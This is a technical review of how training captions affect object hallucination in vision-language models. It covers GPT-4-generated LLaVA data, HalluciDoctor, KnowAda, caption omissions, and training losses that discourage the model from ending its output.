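Training data can also mislead a model more directly, by describing things that are not in the picture. This became a concern in 2023, when developers began using language models to write the text for instruction tuning. Some of that text was wrong. Models trained on corrected versions described fewer things that were not in the image, which is good evidence that the errors carried over. But the corrections also changed the text in other ways, and the models still hallucinated often.

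### How GPT-4 described images it could not see

Developers of text-only models often had a stronger model write their training examples. *Multimodal Foundation Models*, a 2023 survey, notes that no strong model that accepted images was publicly available for this purpose. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, therefore used a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text. They made LLaVA's examples in four steps:

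1. They took photographs from COCO, along with captions and labeled boxes that people had already produced. Each box gives the name of an object and the position of its edges, as fractions of the image's width and height.
2. They gave GPT-4 this text without the image and told it to write as if it could see. The prompt for conversations begins, "You are an AI visual assistant, and you are seeing a single image." It also tells GPT-4 to avoid questions about uncertain details.
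3. They added a few handwritten examples for GPT-4 to imitate.
4. GPT-4 wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to reasoning questions.

LLaVA then learned to give these answers, guesses included, when it received the actual images.

The handwritten examples set an inconsistent standard. In one, the answer says that it is unclear from the photo whether a skier is doing cross-country or downhill skiing. In another, a caption says only that a fire hydrant is "deep in the snow", but the answer says that the hydrant is partially visible.

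One of Liu and colleagues' published examples shows how errors entered GPT-4's descriptions. The captions describe people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. The boxes mark three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars, including the SUV. GPT-4's description puts one backpack "near the left rear wheel", although no caption mentions a wheel and no box marks one. That detail may be right by chance, but others conflict with the boxes. The SUV's box runs from 26% to 79% of the image's width, and the boxes for the other three cars all start at 78% or further right, but GPT-4 put one of those cars behind the SUV and "slightly to the left".

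The human labels may have caused another error. GPT-4 counted a backpack and a suitcase as two bags, but their bounding boxes are almost identical, so someone probably labeled a single bag twice.

MiniGPT-4's 3,500 examples began as detailed image descriptions, which ChatGPT then refined. ChatGPT accepted only text at the time, so it could improve the wording but could not check the descriptions against the images.

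Other developers adopted LLaVA's approach or its data. *SVIT* (2023) used GPT-4 in the same way to produce 4.2 million examples from more detailed human annotations. *MM1* (2024) reused LLaVA's conversations and reasoning examples to train a different model.

### How much of the text was wrong?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, checked both datasets. They counted the share of sentences with each kind of error:

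| Dataset | Absent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% |

These figures depend on automatic labels. An object detector, GroundingDINO, labeled the objects in each image. If it missed a small object, a correct sentence about that object would count as an error. For relations and attributes, Yu and colleagues used BLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

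BLIP may not have been accurate enough for this task. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) later tested in *HalDec-Bench* whether it scored correct sentences higher than incorrect ones. It averaged 52.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Their sentences came from newer models, whose errors can be subtle, so BLIP may have done better on LLaVA's data. Still, the rates for relations and attributes are rough estimates at best.

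The POPEv2 paper found almost no invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's training captions, but it used CHAIR, which covers only COCO's 80 object types. GPT-4 had labels for those types when it wrote the captions, so many of its errors probably involved other things.

### Checking each claim with several models

Yu and colleagues then tried to remove the errors automatically. They reasoned that when several LVLMs answer a question about something not in an image, their answers tend to disagree.

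Their method, HalluciDoctor, first splits a description into short claims about objects, attributes and relations. ChatGPT turns each claim into a question, so "man fish on lawn" becomes "Where is the man fishing?" LVLMs such as BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 answer the question from the image. Another model, BEM, scores how well each answer agrees with the original claim, and the average is the claim's consistency score:

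$$\text{consistency}(c) = \frac{B(c, r_1) + B(c, r_2) + \dots + B(c, r_m)}{m}$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the answers from the $m$ models and $B$ is the agreement score. If three answers score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, their average of 0.43 is below the threshold of 0.5, so HalluciDoctor treats the claim as a hallucination and ChatGPT deletes it. In a description of a girl reading in a purple room, this process removed the claim that a bird was perched near the top of the scene.

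Yu and colleagues called the cleaned dataset LLaVA+. By their automatic labels, the share of sentences with an absent object fell from 28.1% to 8.3%. Wrong relations fell to 20.7% and wrong attributes to 17.1%. People who rated 200 examples from each version gave the cleaned examples more points for accuracy (451 against 371) and about the same for quality.

To choose the threshold, they trained MiniGPT-4 on data cleaned at different levels. They measured its average hallucination rate and its score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning:

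| Threshold | Hallucination rate | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 21.7% | 1,149 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 1,153 |
| 0.3 | 16.1% | 1,179 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 1,207 |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | 1,013 |
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 739 |

Up to a threshold of 0.5, stricter cleaning reduced hallucinations and improved the model's general performance. Above 0.5, hallucinations hardly changed and performance fell sharply, probably because HalluciDoctor was deleting many correct claims. This suggests that the earlier improvement did not come just from having less text.

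### What happened when models trained on the cleaned data?

Yu and colleagues also made a third dataset, LLaVA++, to weaken the link between objects that usually appear together. They took an object that HalluciDoctor had flagged as invented, such as a car, and found its most common companion, perhaps a road. They then looked for scenes containing something that often appears with roads but rarely with cars. Except when one of the counts is very high, their score for such a scene simplifies to

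$$S_i = \frac{m_i}{\max(n_i, 1)}$$

where $m_i$ is how often object $i$ appears with roads and $n_i$ is how often it appears with cars. If cows appeared with roads 30 times and with cars 3 times, they would score 10. The researchers would then insert a car into a picture of cows and add the sentence "There is also a car in the image."

They trained MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl on each dataset with the same settings and asked them to describe 500 new images in detail. These are the shares of sentences with each kind of error:

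| Model | Training data | Absent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA+ | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA++ | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | LLaVA | 32.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | LLaVA+ | 22.2% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl | LLaVA++ | 19.3% | 17.6% | 16.5% |

The comparison between LLaVA and LLaVA+ is the best evidence here that errors pass from the data into the model. The images, number of examples and training settings were the same, and both models improved on all three measures.

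However, the text's length changed along with its accuracy, falling about 9% on average, from 96.1 to 87.8 words. HalluciDoctor may also have deleted correct details that the checking models could not detect. Such details might themselves encourage guessing, a possibility that a later project, KnowAda, examined. Deleting the same amount of text at random would have been a useful control.

MiniGPT-4 also improved on POPE, where the length of a description does not matter. On the adversarial questions, the published scores imply that it said an absent object was present about 62% of the time after training on LLaVA, 44% after LLaVA+ and 37% after LLaVA++. The share of present objects it recognized fell by only about 7 percentage points.

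The further gains from LLaVA++ are harder to interpret. This dataset changed which objects appeared together, but it also added edited images and more examples with accurate text, and any of these changes could have helped.

Errors in the instruction data also can't explain all of the model's errors. After cleaning, 8.3% of the sentences in the data mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, but MiniGPT-4 did so in 19.6% of its sentences. The two figures come from different images and somewhat different labels, but the gap is large.

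### Did InstructBLIP do better because people wrote its data?

Before HalluciDoctor, Li and colleagues had compared existing models and suggested that machine-written instructions might cause hallucinations. When they asked for short captions, 3.7% of InstructBLIP's captions contained an invented object, compared with 32.7% of LLaVA's. InstructBLIP's training text came from public datasets and was relatively short, while most of the other models relied on longer text from language models.

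Caption length accounts for some of this difference, since LLaVA's captions were more than seven times as long. If each mentioned object has the same independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance that a caption with $k$ objects contains an error is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The error rates per object were 2.6% for InstructBLIP and 10.5% for LLaVA. Together with the rates per caption, these imply that InstructBLIP mentioned about 1.4 objects per caption and LLaVA about 3.6. If InstructBLIP had mentioned 3.6 objects with the same error rate, about 9% of its captions would have contained an error. That is more than twice its actual rate but well below LLaVA's. The true gap may be smaller, because a very short caption usually names only the most obvious objects, which are easiest to get right.

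The models also differ in how they connect the vision encoder to the language model. InstructBLIP uses a network called a Q-Former, which is more complex than LLaVA's single matrix. Some of InstructBLIP's data was also machine-made. *SVIT* notes that the model's 26 public datasets included LLaVA's, so InstructBLIP had trained on some of GPT-4's errors too.

MiniGPT-4's results also give reason for doubt. ChatGPT had edited MiniGPT-4's instruction data, but only 9.5% of the model's short captions contained an invented object. When Li and colleagues asked for a "brief description" instead, MiniGPT-4 wrote longer captions than LLaVA, but about half as many of them contained errors (31.5% against 62.7%). Neither caption length nor the use of machine-written data is enough to explain these results.

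### Captions from models that can see

Developers soon had better models to write their training data. *To See is to Believe* (2023) points out incorrect answers in LLaVA's dataset and replaces the dataset with examples written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. A model that receives the image does not have to guess where a backpack is from a list of coordinates, but it can still hallucinate.

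Saito and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked ten models for detailed captions and had people check about 93,000 sentences, excluding any that the annotators could not judge. These are some of the results:

| Model | Sentences with an error | Average sentences per caption |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V | 26.6% | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 19.1% | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 6.4 |
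| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 4.5 |

Even a low error rate per sentence can leave errors in many captions. If errors were independent, about 26% of GPT-5's captions and 93% of ShareGPT4V's would contain at least one. The actual shares are probably somewhat lower, since errors tend to cluster in difficult images.

How often machine-written captions contain errors depends heavily on the type of image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, had people correct long captions that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for 1,000 images. They found at least one error in 26% of the captions for nature photographs, 41% for charts, 68% for screenshots of software, 88% for movie frames and 90% for posters. Most errors in the movie and poster captions were about spatial relations, while most in the chart and software captions were misread text. The researchers had chosen images that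 were likely to cause hallucinations, so the rates would be lower in an ordinary training set.

Video captions also contain many errors. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), 30.3% of captions from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46.4% from Qwen3.8-27B misstated something visible. Gemini wrote the shortest captions and left out more.

As captions improve, the remaining errors become harder to find. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the wrong words in Gemini 3 Pro's captions, its F1 score was only 0.12. It scored 0.66 on errors that another model had deliberately inserted, so tests with artificial errors can make automatic checking look much better than it is.

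Filtering can still help if developers discard most of the text. Saito and colleagues used Llama 4 to score sentences and kept the top 20%. This reduced the error rate for GPT-4o's sentences from 8.2% to 5.0%.

### Does a student model inherit its teacher's errors?

Models now also write pretraining captions, which replace alt-text, the short descriptions that websites attach to images. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared several datasets of these captions in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*. They had GPT-4o split 1,000 captions from each dataset into separate details and check every detail against the image.

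Only 29.7% of the captions in the Recap-DataComp-1B dataset were free of errors. In CapsFusion-120M, 72.3% were error-free, but the captions averaged just 2.6 details. Zhang and colleagues at Tencent trained a captioning model to hallucinate less and used it to make Hunyuan-Recap100M, whose captions averaged 8.1 details and were error-free 77.9% of the time.

They then trained the same type of model on 20 million image-caption pairs from each of four sources and tested the models' own captions. They repeated the test after giving all four models the same fine-tuning. The table shows the share of captions without errors:

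| Source of training captions | After pretraining | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 33.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 73.9% | 71.9% |
| Original alt-text | 68.4% | 39.3% |

After pretraining, the model trained on the least accurate synthetic captions made the most errors, and the one trained on the most accurate made the fewest. A gap remained after fine-tuning on identical data. Recap-DataComp-1B had different images from the Hunyuan dataset, but this probably does not explain why the model trained on Recap-DataComp-1B did poorly. The test images also came from DataComp, which should have given that model an advantage.

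Qwen2-VL-7B offers a closer comparison, because Tencent built its captioning model from it. A student model trained on captions from Tencent's version produced more error-free captions than one trained on captions from the original, by 8.8 percentage points after pretraining and 5.7 after fine-tuning. Tencent's version had also learned to include more factual knowledge from the alt-text, so its lower error rate may not be the only reason for the difference.

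The alt-text result suggests that the measure may favor short captions. A model trained on short alt-text probably writes short captions, which have fewer chances to contain an error. Its score fell by 29 points after fine-tuning, perhaps because it had learned to write longer captions.

GPT-4o may also have been lenient toward captions similar in style to its own. It had drafted the captions that Tencent used to train its captioning model, although people then corrected them, and Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4o was worse at detecting errors in its own captions than in those of most other models. On HallusionBench, a separate hallucination test, the Hunyuan student still beat the Recap-DataComp-1B student, but by a smaller margin (36.4 against 32.8 after fine-tuning).

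Learning from another model does not always increase hallucinations. *Hide to See* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's accuracy on POPE barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.7%. But this experiment used reasoning instead of captions, and POPE would miss errors about anything other than COCO's objects. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that even accurate captions from a teacher can cause trouble if they describe details that the student cannot see.

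### Replacing the teacher with people

Developers can avoid a teacher model's errors by asking people to describe the images. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) argues that the strongest open models of the time were in effect copies of closed ones, because they relied heavily on data generated by closed models. For the PixMo dataset, people described images aloud and software transcribed their speech. The Molmo models trained on PixMo and performed well against larger closed models, so a strong LVLM does not need another LVLM's captions. We cannot tell from this result how much the human captions reduced hallucinations, because Molmo also differed from its competitors in other ways.

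Human descriptions can contain errors too. Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, had Qwen3-VL-235B rewrite PixMo's captions in five languages. The model could use the image to check the transcript but not to add anything new. Reviewers judged 83.2% of the English captions and 96.4% of the Italian ones faithful to the image. Both sets came from English transcripts, so part of the gap may reflect how strict the reviewers were. Baiamonte and colleagues traced some errors to transcription software mistakes that Qwen3-VL repeated when the image did not help correct them.

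They also had the model write new answers to questions that people had asked about images. About 40% of its answers to counting questions gave a wrong number, which people had to correct by hand.

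## What do captions that say too little, or too much, teach a model?

An accurate caption can still be poor training material if it leaves out most of the image or includes details that the model cannot make out and so learns to guess. Experiments suggest that both kinds of caption affect what a model learns, but the evidence that short captions cause hallucinations is indirect, and much of the gain from removing difficult details seems to come from models writing less.

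### What short captions leave out

Suppose a photograph shows a monorail in Las Vegas with three limousines parked under the track, and its caption is "A monorail in Las Vegas". Training adjusts the model to predict those five words, so the model gets no correction if it misses the limousines. It also can't learn from the caption that the photograph has no bicycle, because the caption doesn't mention the limousines either, and they are in the photograph.

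People tend to leave the same kinds of information out of captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain this with a theory from linguistics that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who photographs two pets will write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog", and has no reason to add that there are no parrots.

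To see how much this affects training data, they searched several datasets for keywords such as "right of", then checked samples by hand to exclude phrases like "right of way". In LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images and their alt-text, they estimated that 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation, 1.7% gave a count and 0.1% contained a negation. The word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%. LLaVA-1.5's training text had more of all three (4.7%, 6.0% and 1.4%), but many of the spatial descriptions and counts that GPT-4 wrote for it were wrong.

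Models trained on this data did badly on the same skills. In one test, models were shown an object and asked which of four attributes it did not have. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly 33% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o 22%, while guessing would give 25%. These are older models, and the match between rare training examples and low scores is only a correlation. Negation might be hard to learn from any data.

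Longer captions do not automatically fill the gaps. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions, three of them from existing datasets. These are the percentages of captions with each kind of information:

| Information in the caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Kamath and colleagues' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
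| Spatial relations | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Counts | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Before or after | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

The LLaVA and PixMo instructions ask for counts and positions, and people included more of both. Only the last set of instructions asks for all four kinds. When people were instead required to write more, they mostly added more of what they already tended to mention.

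They also tested whether the missing information matters for training, using counting as the example. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on two datasets of about 26,000 examples each. The model answered 50.7% of counting questions correctly when 7% of the examples included counts, and 54.4% when 39% did. The improvement is small, and some of it may come from practice with the question format, because the added examples were counting questions.

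### How omissions shape the vision encoder

Short captions can also affect the vectors that the language model receives. Vision encoders such as CLIP learn by matching images with their captions. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $x_i$ be the vector for image $i$ and $y_j$ the vector for caption $j$. The image half of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

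where $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The encoder has to produce the image vector without knowing which features the caption mentions, so it does best to emphasize the features that captions usually mention.

A toy example shows the effect. Suppose every caption names the object in an image, but only half of them name its color. Let the image vector have length 1 and two parts, $a$ for the object and $b$ for the color. A caption that names only the object has the vector $(1, 0)$, and one that names both has $(1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2})$. The average similarity between image and caption is then

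$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.85a + 0.35b$$

which is highest when $a$ is about 2.4 times $b$. If every caption named the color, the two parts would be equal. The real loss also pushes mismatched pairs apart, which this example ignores, but the pull toward frequently mentioned features is the same.

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) tested how the completeness of captions affects an encoder, using images of handwritten digits that varied in color, size, thickness and other attributes. A full caption listed the digit and all its attributes, as in "1-thickening-swelling-fractures-large-blue". They kept the images the same and changed how many attributes the captions included. With more complete captions, the encoder became less biased toward the digit over its attributes, and its accuracy rose. They then trained five models,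 each on captions that always included a different feature, and each model became biased toward that feature.

To measure this preference, they calculated how much more similar the vectors of two images are when the images share an object than when they don't, then subtracted the same difference for attributes. Most existing encoders had a positive score, which means that objects affect their vectors more than attributes do. Overall word frequency can't explain this, because attribute words were more common than object words in LAION-2B. The preference depends on how likely a caption is to mention a feature when the image has it.

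The researchers also trained CLIP models on real photographs with full captions, half captions and quarter captions. Fuller captions brought the image and text vectors closer together, and the model trained on full captions was clearly better at matching images to text than the one trained on half captions.

These experiments are good evidence that omissions change an encoder, but they do not show that the change makes an LVLM hallucinate, because Schrodi and colleagues did not connect their encoders to language models. A language model would plausibly guess a tomato's color if the encoder represented it only faintly. But among the 98 existing encoders they examined, those with a stronger preference for objects did not tend to be worse at recognizing attributes.

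Longer captions have had mixed effects on this sort of training. *LAION-BVD* (2026), which presents a large video dataset, reports that models trained on machine-written captions were 27% better at image retrieval than models trained on the original captions, but 36% less accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object. Captions of about seven words on the main object slightly improved classification. *TextTeacher* (2026), which uses captions to help train image classifiers, found no clear trend with caption length.

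Many encoders cut off long captions, so any detail after the cutoff has no effect on them. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026), 16 models with short text windows truncated at least 94% of the captions in DOCCI, a set of photographs with long descriptions written by people.

### How a true detail can teach guessing

Now suppose the caption does mention the three limousines, but the model can't count them from its image vectors. If training captions of similar scenes give the number as two in 50% of cases, three in 30% and four in 20%, the model gets the lowest loss by assigning those probabilities to the three words. If it then picks the most likely word when captioning such a scene, it will write "two" and be wrong half the time. The training captions were all correct, but none taught the model to write "some cars" when it can't count them.

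*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* calls this a supervision-perception mismatch and tests it on a small scale. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on between 2,500 and 10,000 detailed descriptions from Qwen3-VL-8B, a much stronger model. LLaVA's F1 score on POPE fell below its original 85.9, and fell further as they added data. It also hallucinated more in its descriptions on AMBER. However, some of Qwen3-VL's descriptions were probably wrong, and the researchers did not train a comparison model on simpler descriptions, so the test can't separate the effect of difficult details from that of false ones.

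Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, had reached a similar explanation by examining LLaVA's training data. They concluded that GPT-4 had described objects from COCO's labels that were so small, blurred or hidden that even people had trouble finding them, and had not added absent ones. This seems to conflict with HalluciDoctor's estimate that 28.1% of the sentences in LLaVA's data mentioned an absent object. But HalluciDoctor relied on an object detector, which would miss many of these hard-to-see objects, so some of the objects it counted as absent may have been in the images.

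Zhai and colleagues tested LLaVA on 100 images, keeping its captions to around 100 words and nine objects so that length would not skew the comparison. With a vision encoder that took images 224 pixels wide, 19.3% of the objects it mentioned were not in the image, compared with 16.0% for the same language model with a 336-pixel encoder. Clearer vision therefore helped, as the mismatch explanation predicts, but it should reduce errors whatever the training captions contain.

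They next used a separate recognition model to find which of COCO's labeled objects were hard to detect, and put brackets around those objects in LLaVA's training captions. After training on the marked captions, LLaVA used brackets in its own descriptions of new images. Of the objects it put in brackets, 63.9% were not in the image, compared with 17.1% of the others. The bracketed objects in the training captions came from human labels and were mostly real, so training on true but hard-to-see details had taught the model to guess.

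The published averages imply that LLaVA still invented about 2.4 objects per caption after this training, as many as before, but put almost half of them in brackets. Zhai and colleagues report a 44% reduction in hallucinations, but they appear not to have counted the bracketed objects as errors.

They also trained a control layer that adjusts the model's last internal vector $e$ before it chooses a word:

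$$e' = e + \varepsilon W e$$

Here $W$ is a trained matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a setting between −1 and 1. The researchers trained the −1 setting on captions that mentioned only easily detected objects, and the +1 setting on the original captions. For the smaller LLaVA model, which they trained without brackets, the share of invented objects was 26.6% at +1 and 20.9% at −1. The captions at −1 were longer than those at +1 and covered about as much of the image, so the improvement did not come from writing less.

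### Removing the details that a model gets wrong

Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested the explanation more directly by tailoring captions to each model. Their method, KnowAda, has three steps:

1. Google's Gemini turns a caption into questions, about 13 on average, such as "How many limousines are parked underneath the track?"
2. The model that will train on the caption answers each question ten times from the image, and Gemini marks the answers against the caption.
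3. Gemini rewrites the caption to remove or blur any detail that the model got wrong too often. For example, "three limousines" becomes "vehicles".

The difficulty of question $i$ is the share of wrong answers:

$$df_i = \frac{|I_i|}{|C_i| + |I_i|}$$

where $C_i$ is the set of correct answers and $I_i$ the set of incorrect ones. KnowAda treats a detail as unknown to the model if $df_i$ is greater than a threshold $T$. In one example, the model identifies the monorail correctly six times out of ten and the number of limousines four times out of ten, so the difficulties are 0.4 and 0.6. At a threshold of 50%, the monorail stays and the number goes. At 70%, both stay, because both difficulties are below 0.7. (The paper says that both would be unknown at 70%, which contradicts its definition.) At 20%, the threshold in the main experiments, both go.

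Yanuka and colleagues fine-tuned several small LVLMs on DOCCI, using either the original captions or the adapted ones. They also did this with captions that Gemini had written for the same images. People then checked each statement in the models' own captions:

| Model | Training captions | Statements that contradict the image | Coverage of the human description | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Human | 33.4% | 48.1% | 109 |
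| LLaVA-7B | Human, adapted | 17.1% | 31.8% | 55 |
| LLaVA-7B | Gemini | 19.3% | 65.3% | 79 |
| LLaVA-7B | Gemini, adapted | 15.8% | 47.4% | 54 |
| PaliGemma | Human | 20.4% | 43.2% | 62 |
| PaliGemma | Human, adapted | 18.3% | 38.9% | 65 |

The paper appears to swap its formulas for contradiction "precision" and "recall", which changes how to read the first column. Under the printed formula, 33.4% would be the number of contradictions divided by the number of facts in the human description. But the paper also reports that 66.6% of LLaVA's statements were correct, and the two figures add up to 100%, so 33.4% must be a share of LLaVA's statements.

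Training on adapted human captions cut LLaVA's rate of false statements by about half, but the model also covered a third less of the human description and wrote half as many words. The judgments cover only 20 images per model. An automatic check of a much larger test set found a smaller drop, from 47.2% to 33.7%.

With unadapted captions, LLaVA made more false statements after training on human captions than after training on Gemini's, although Yanuka and colleagues considered the human captions more reliable. The human captions were longer and had slightly more details that the model couldn't identify. A model can therefore hallucinate more after training on more accurate text, which the mismatch explanation predicts but caption errors alone wouldn't explain.

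KnowAda may not need to target the details a particular model gets wrong. When the researchers removed details at random instead, the automatic check found contradictions in 34.7% of LLaVA's statements, almost as low as KnowAda's 33.7%. LLaVA's statements also covered slightly less of the description with random removal (23.9% against 25.8%). About half of the questions counted as unknown at this threshold, so random removal must also have deleted many difficult details, which makes the comparison less clean. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit came from having fewer details of any kind.

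PaliGemma's results suggest the same. After training on adapted human captions, its captions did not get shorter, and its rate of false statements fell by only two percentage points. But in another experiment, with 95,000 image-caption pairs from the PixelProse dataset, its captions became a third shorter. The automatic check found that contradictions fell from 44.1% to 35.0%, while coverage stayed at about 38%. At least in that case, the model mostly dropped statements that were false or that the check could not confirm.

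### Captions that discourage a model from stopping

Very detailed captions may also cause hallucinations by teaching a model to keep writing after it has described everything it can see. A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token. Wherever a caption continues, ordinary training makes the caption's next token more likely and every other token less likely, including the end token, even if the model would have stopped there.

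In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) first checked whether LLaVA-1.5's tendency to stop writing depends on the image. When they added noise to the image, which left less to describe, the end token became more likely. It became less likely when they put a second image beside the first or hid the beginning of the caption. The model therefore seems to compare what it has written with what it detects in the image.

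They then changed the training loss so that it no longer discouraged stopping. Where a caption continues, the end token is simply left out of the calculation. If $z_j$ is the model's score for token $j$, the probability of the correct token $y$ becomes

$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j \neq \text{end}} \exp(z_j)}$$

The model still learns to stop where the caption stops. After further training on LLaVA's instruction data with this loss, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and their average length fell from 101 to 76. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 15.4% to 11.3%. The captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the images, down from 77.1% to 74.3%.

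When Yue and colleagues trained on the same data with the ordinary loss, hallucinations stayed near their original level. Because the captions were the same, this is strong evidence that the pressure against stopping matters. Cutting off the captions or favoring short ones during generation also reduced hallucinations, but these methods either worked less well or left out more objects that were in the image.

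They also looked for the training examples that do most to discourage stopping. For each example, a reference model calculated

$$S = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{continue}} \log(1 - p_i) + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{end}} \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability it gave to stopping at position $i$. If the model put a 90% probability on stopping but the caption went on, the first sum would add about 2.3 to the score. If it put only 10% on stopping, it would add about 0.1. The second term lowers the score of examples that teach the model to stop where it otherwise would not. The researchers removed a fifth of LLaVA's instruction data in different ways and trained the model again:

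| Examples removed | Average training length | Average caption length | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that were invented | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 58 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Highest scores | 168 | 46 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| Random | 178 | 69 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% |
| Lowest scores | 177 | 101 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

Removing the lowest-scoring examples barely changed the length of the training text but nearly doubled the length of the model's captions, so the model was not just copying the average length of its data. The experiment shows that some examples make a model keep writing after it would otherwise have stopped, and that this adds errors. But the score does not measure whether an object is visible, so the idea that the model would have stopped at the limit of what it can detect is an inference. Removing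 random examples also lowered the share of invented objects by two points, which suggests that results vary somewhat between training runs.

### Does writing less make each statement more accurate?

A shorter caption has fewer chances to contain an error. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found that InstructBLIP hallucinated about ten times as much in long captions as in short ones. Yanuka and colleagues found that errors also become more common later in a caption in all of their models. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) argues that length itself is not the cause. In its experiments, changing the image or the preceding text made hallucinations appear earlier, which suggests that the model's growing reliance on context is responsible.

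*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, compared models that differed only in their training data. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on more concise data wrote captions that were 59% shorter and had 19% fewer hallucinated mentions, with no loss of coverage. The company credits the reduction in hallucinations to brevity, not to better use of the image. If both percentages refer to the same captions, false mentions per word roughly doubled, although the share of claims that were correct rose by nearly two percentage points. The model may mainly have learned to leave out filler.

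*EVA-Cap* (2026) reports a similar result for video. Adding a reward for accuracy made captions shorter and reduced total hallucinations, but the captions missed more events, and hallucinations per 1,000 tokens rose from 8.1 to 8.9.

Training can reduce errors without losing so much detail. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) compares three ways to build training pairs of a preferred and a rejected caption. In its published example, all three methods removed the false content, but one made the caption much shorter, while the other two kept it closer to its original length. Still, *ReflectCAP* (2026) notes that many existing methods improve accuracy without a similar gain in coverage.

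Very long captions may not be worth the risk. *CaptionQA* (2025) measures how well a caption can replace its image for answering questions. Going from 21 to 317 words improved the average result by 33.8%, but going from 317 to 471 words added only 0.35%. Newer models still face a trade-off between how much of the image a caption covers and how much information it gives for its length. *CapProbe* (2026), whose examples include captions from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no model that led on both.

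### Do the two faults conflict?

In principle, a caption could avoid both faults by mentioning everything the model can detect and nothing else. Both faults are mismatches between the text and what the model can detect, so making every caption longer or shorter is not a general solution. A longer caption may still omit which objects are absent, and a shorter one may still include the name of a hotel whose sign the model cannot read.

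In practice, the two aims conflict if developers treat the model's current abilities as fixed. KnowAda would remove the number of limousines from a caption if a model often miscounted them, but Kamath and colleagues improved a model's counting by adding more counts to its training data. If developers removed every count that a model got wrong, the model would have less opportunity to learn. However, Kamath and colleagues tested a model by asking it to count, while the KnowAda experiment looked for false statements in descriptions that a model wrote freely. Training on more counts could improve a model's answers about numbers and also lead it to include more wrong numbers in its descriptions.

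The best caption may therefore depend on which part of the model is learning. An encoder that is still training can learn to represent a feature because captions mention it, as in the experiments with digits. If the encoder is frozen, more detailed captions cannot add information to its vectors, but they can teach the language model to make better use of the information already there. This remains a hypothesis because no experiment described here varied caption detail separately in the two stages.

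The mismatch also can't account for every invented object. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* describes a test in which LLaVA-1.5-7B captioned 500 COCO images and then answered a yes-or-no question about whether each object it had invented was present. Removing the objects for which it answered "no" lowered the share of invented objects from 14.3% to 9.3%, which implies that it answered "no" for nearly 40% of the invented objects. For those objects, the model had some ability to give the right answer but did not use it when writing the caption.

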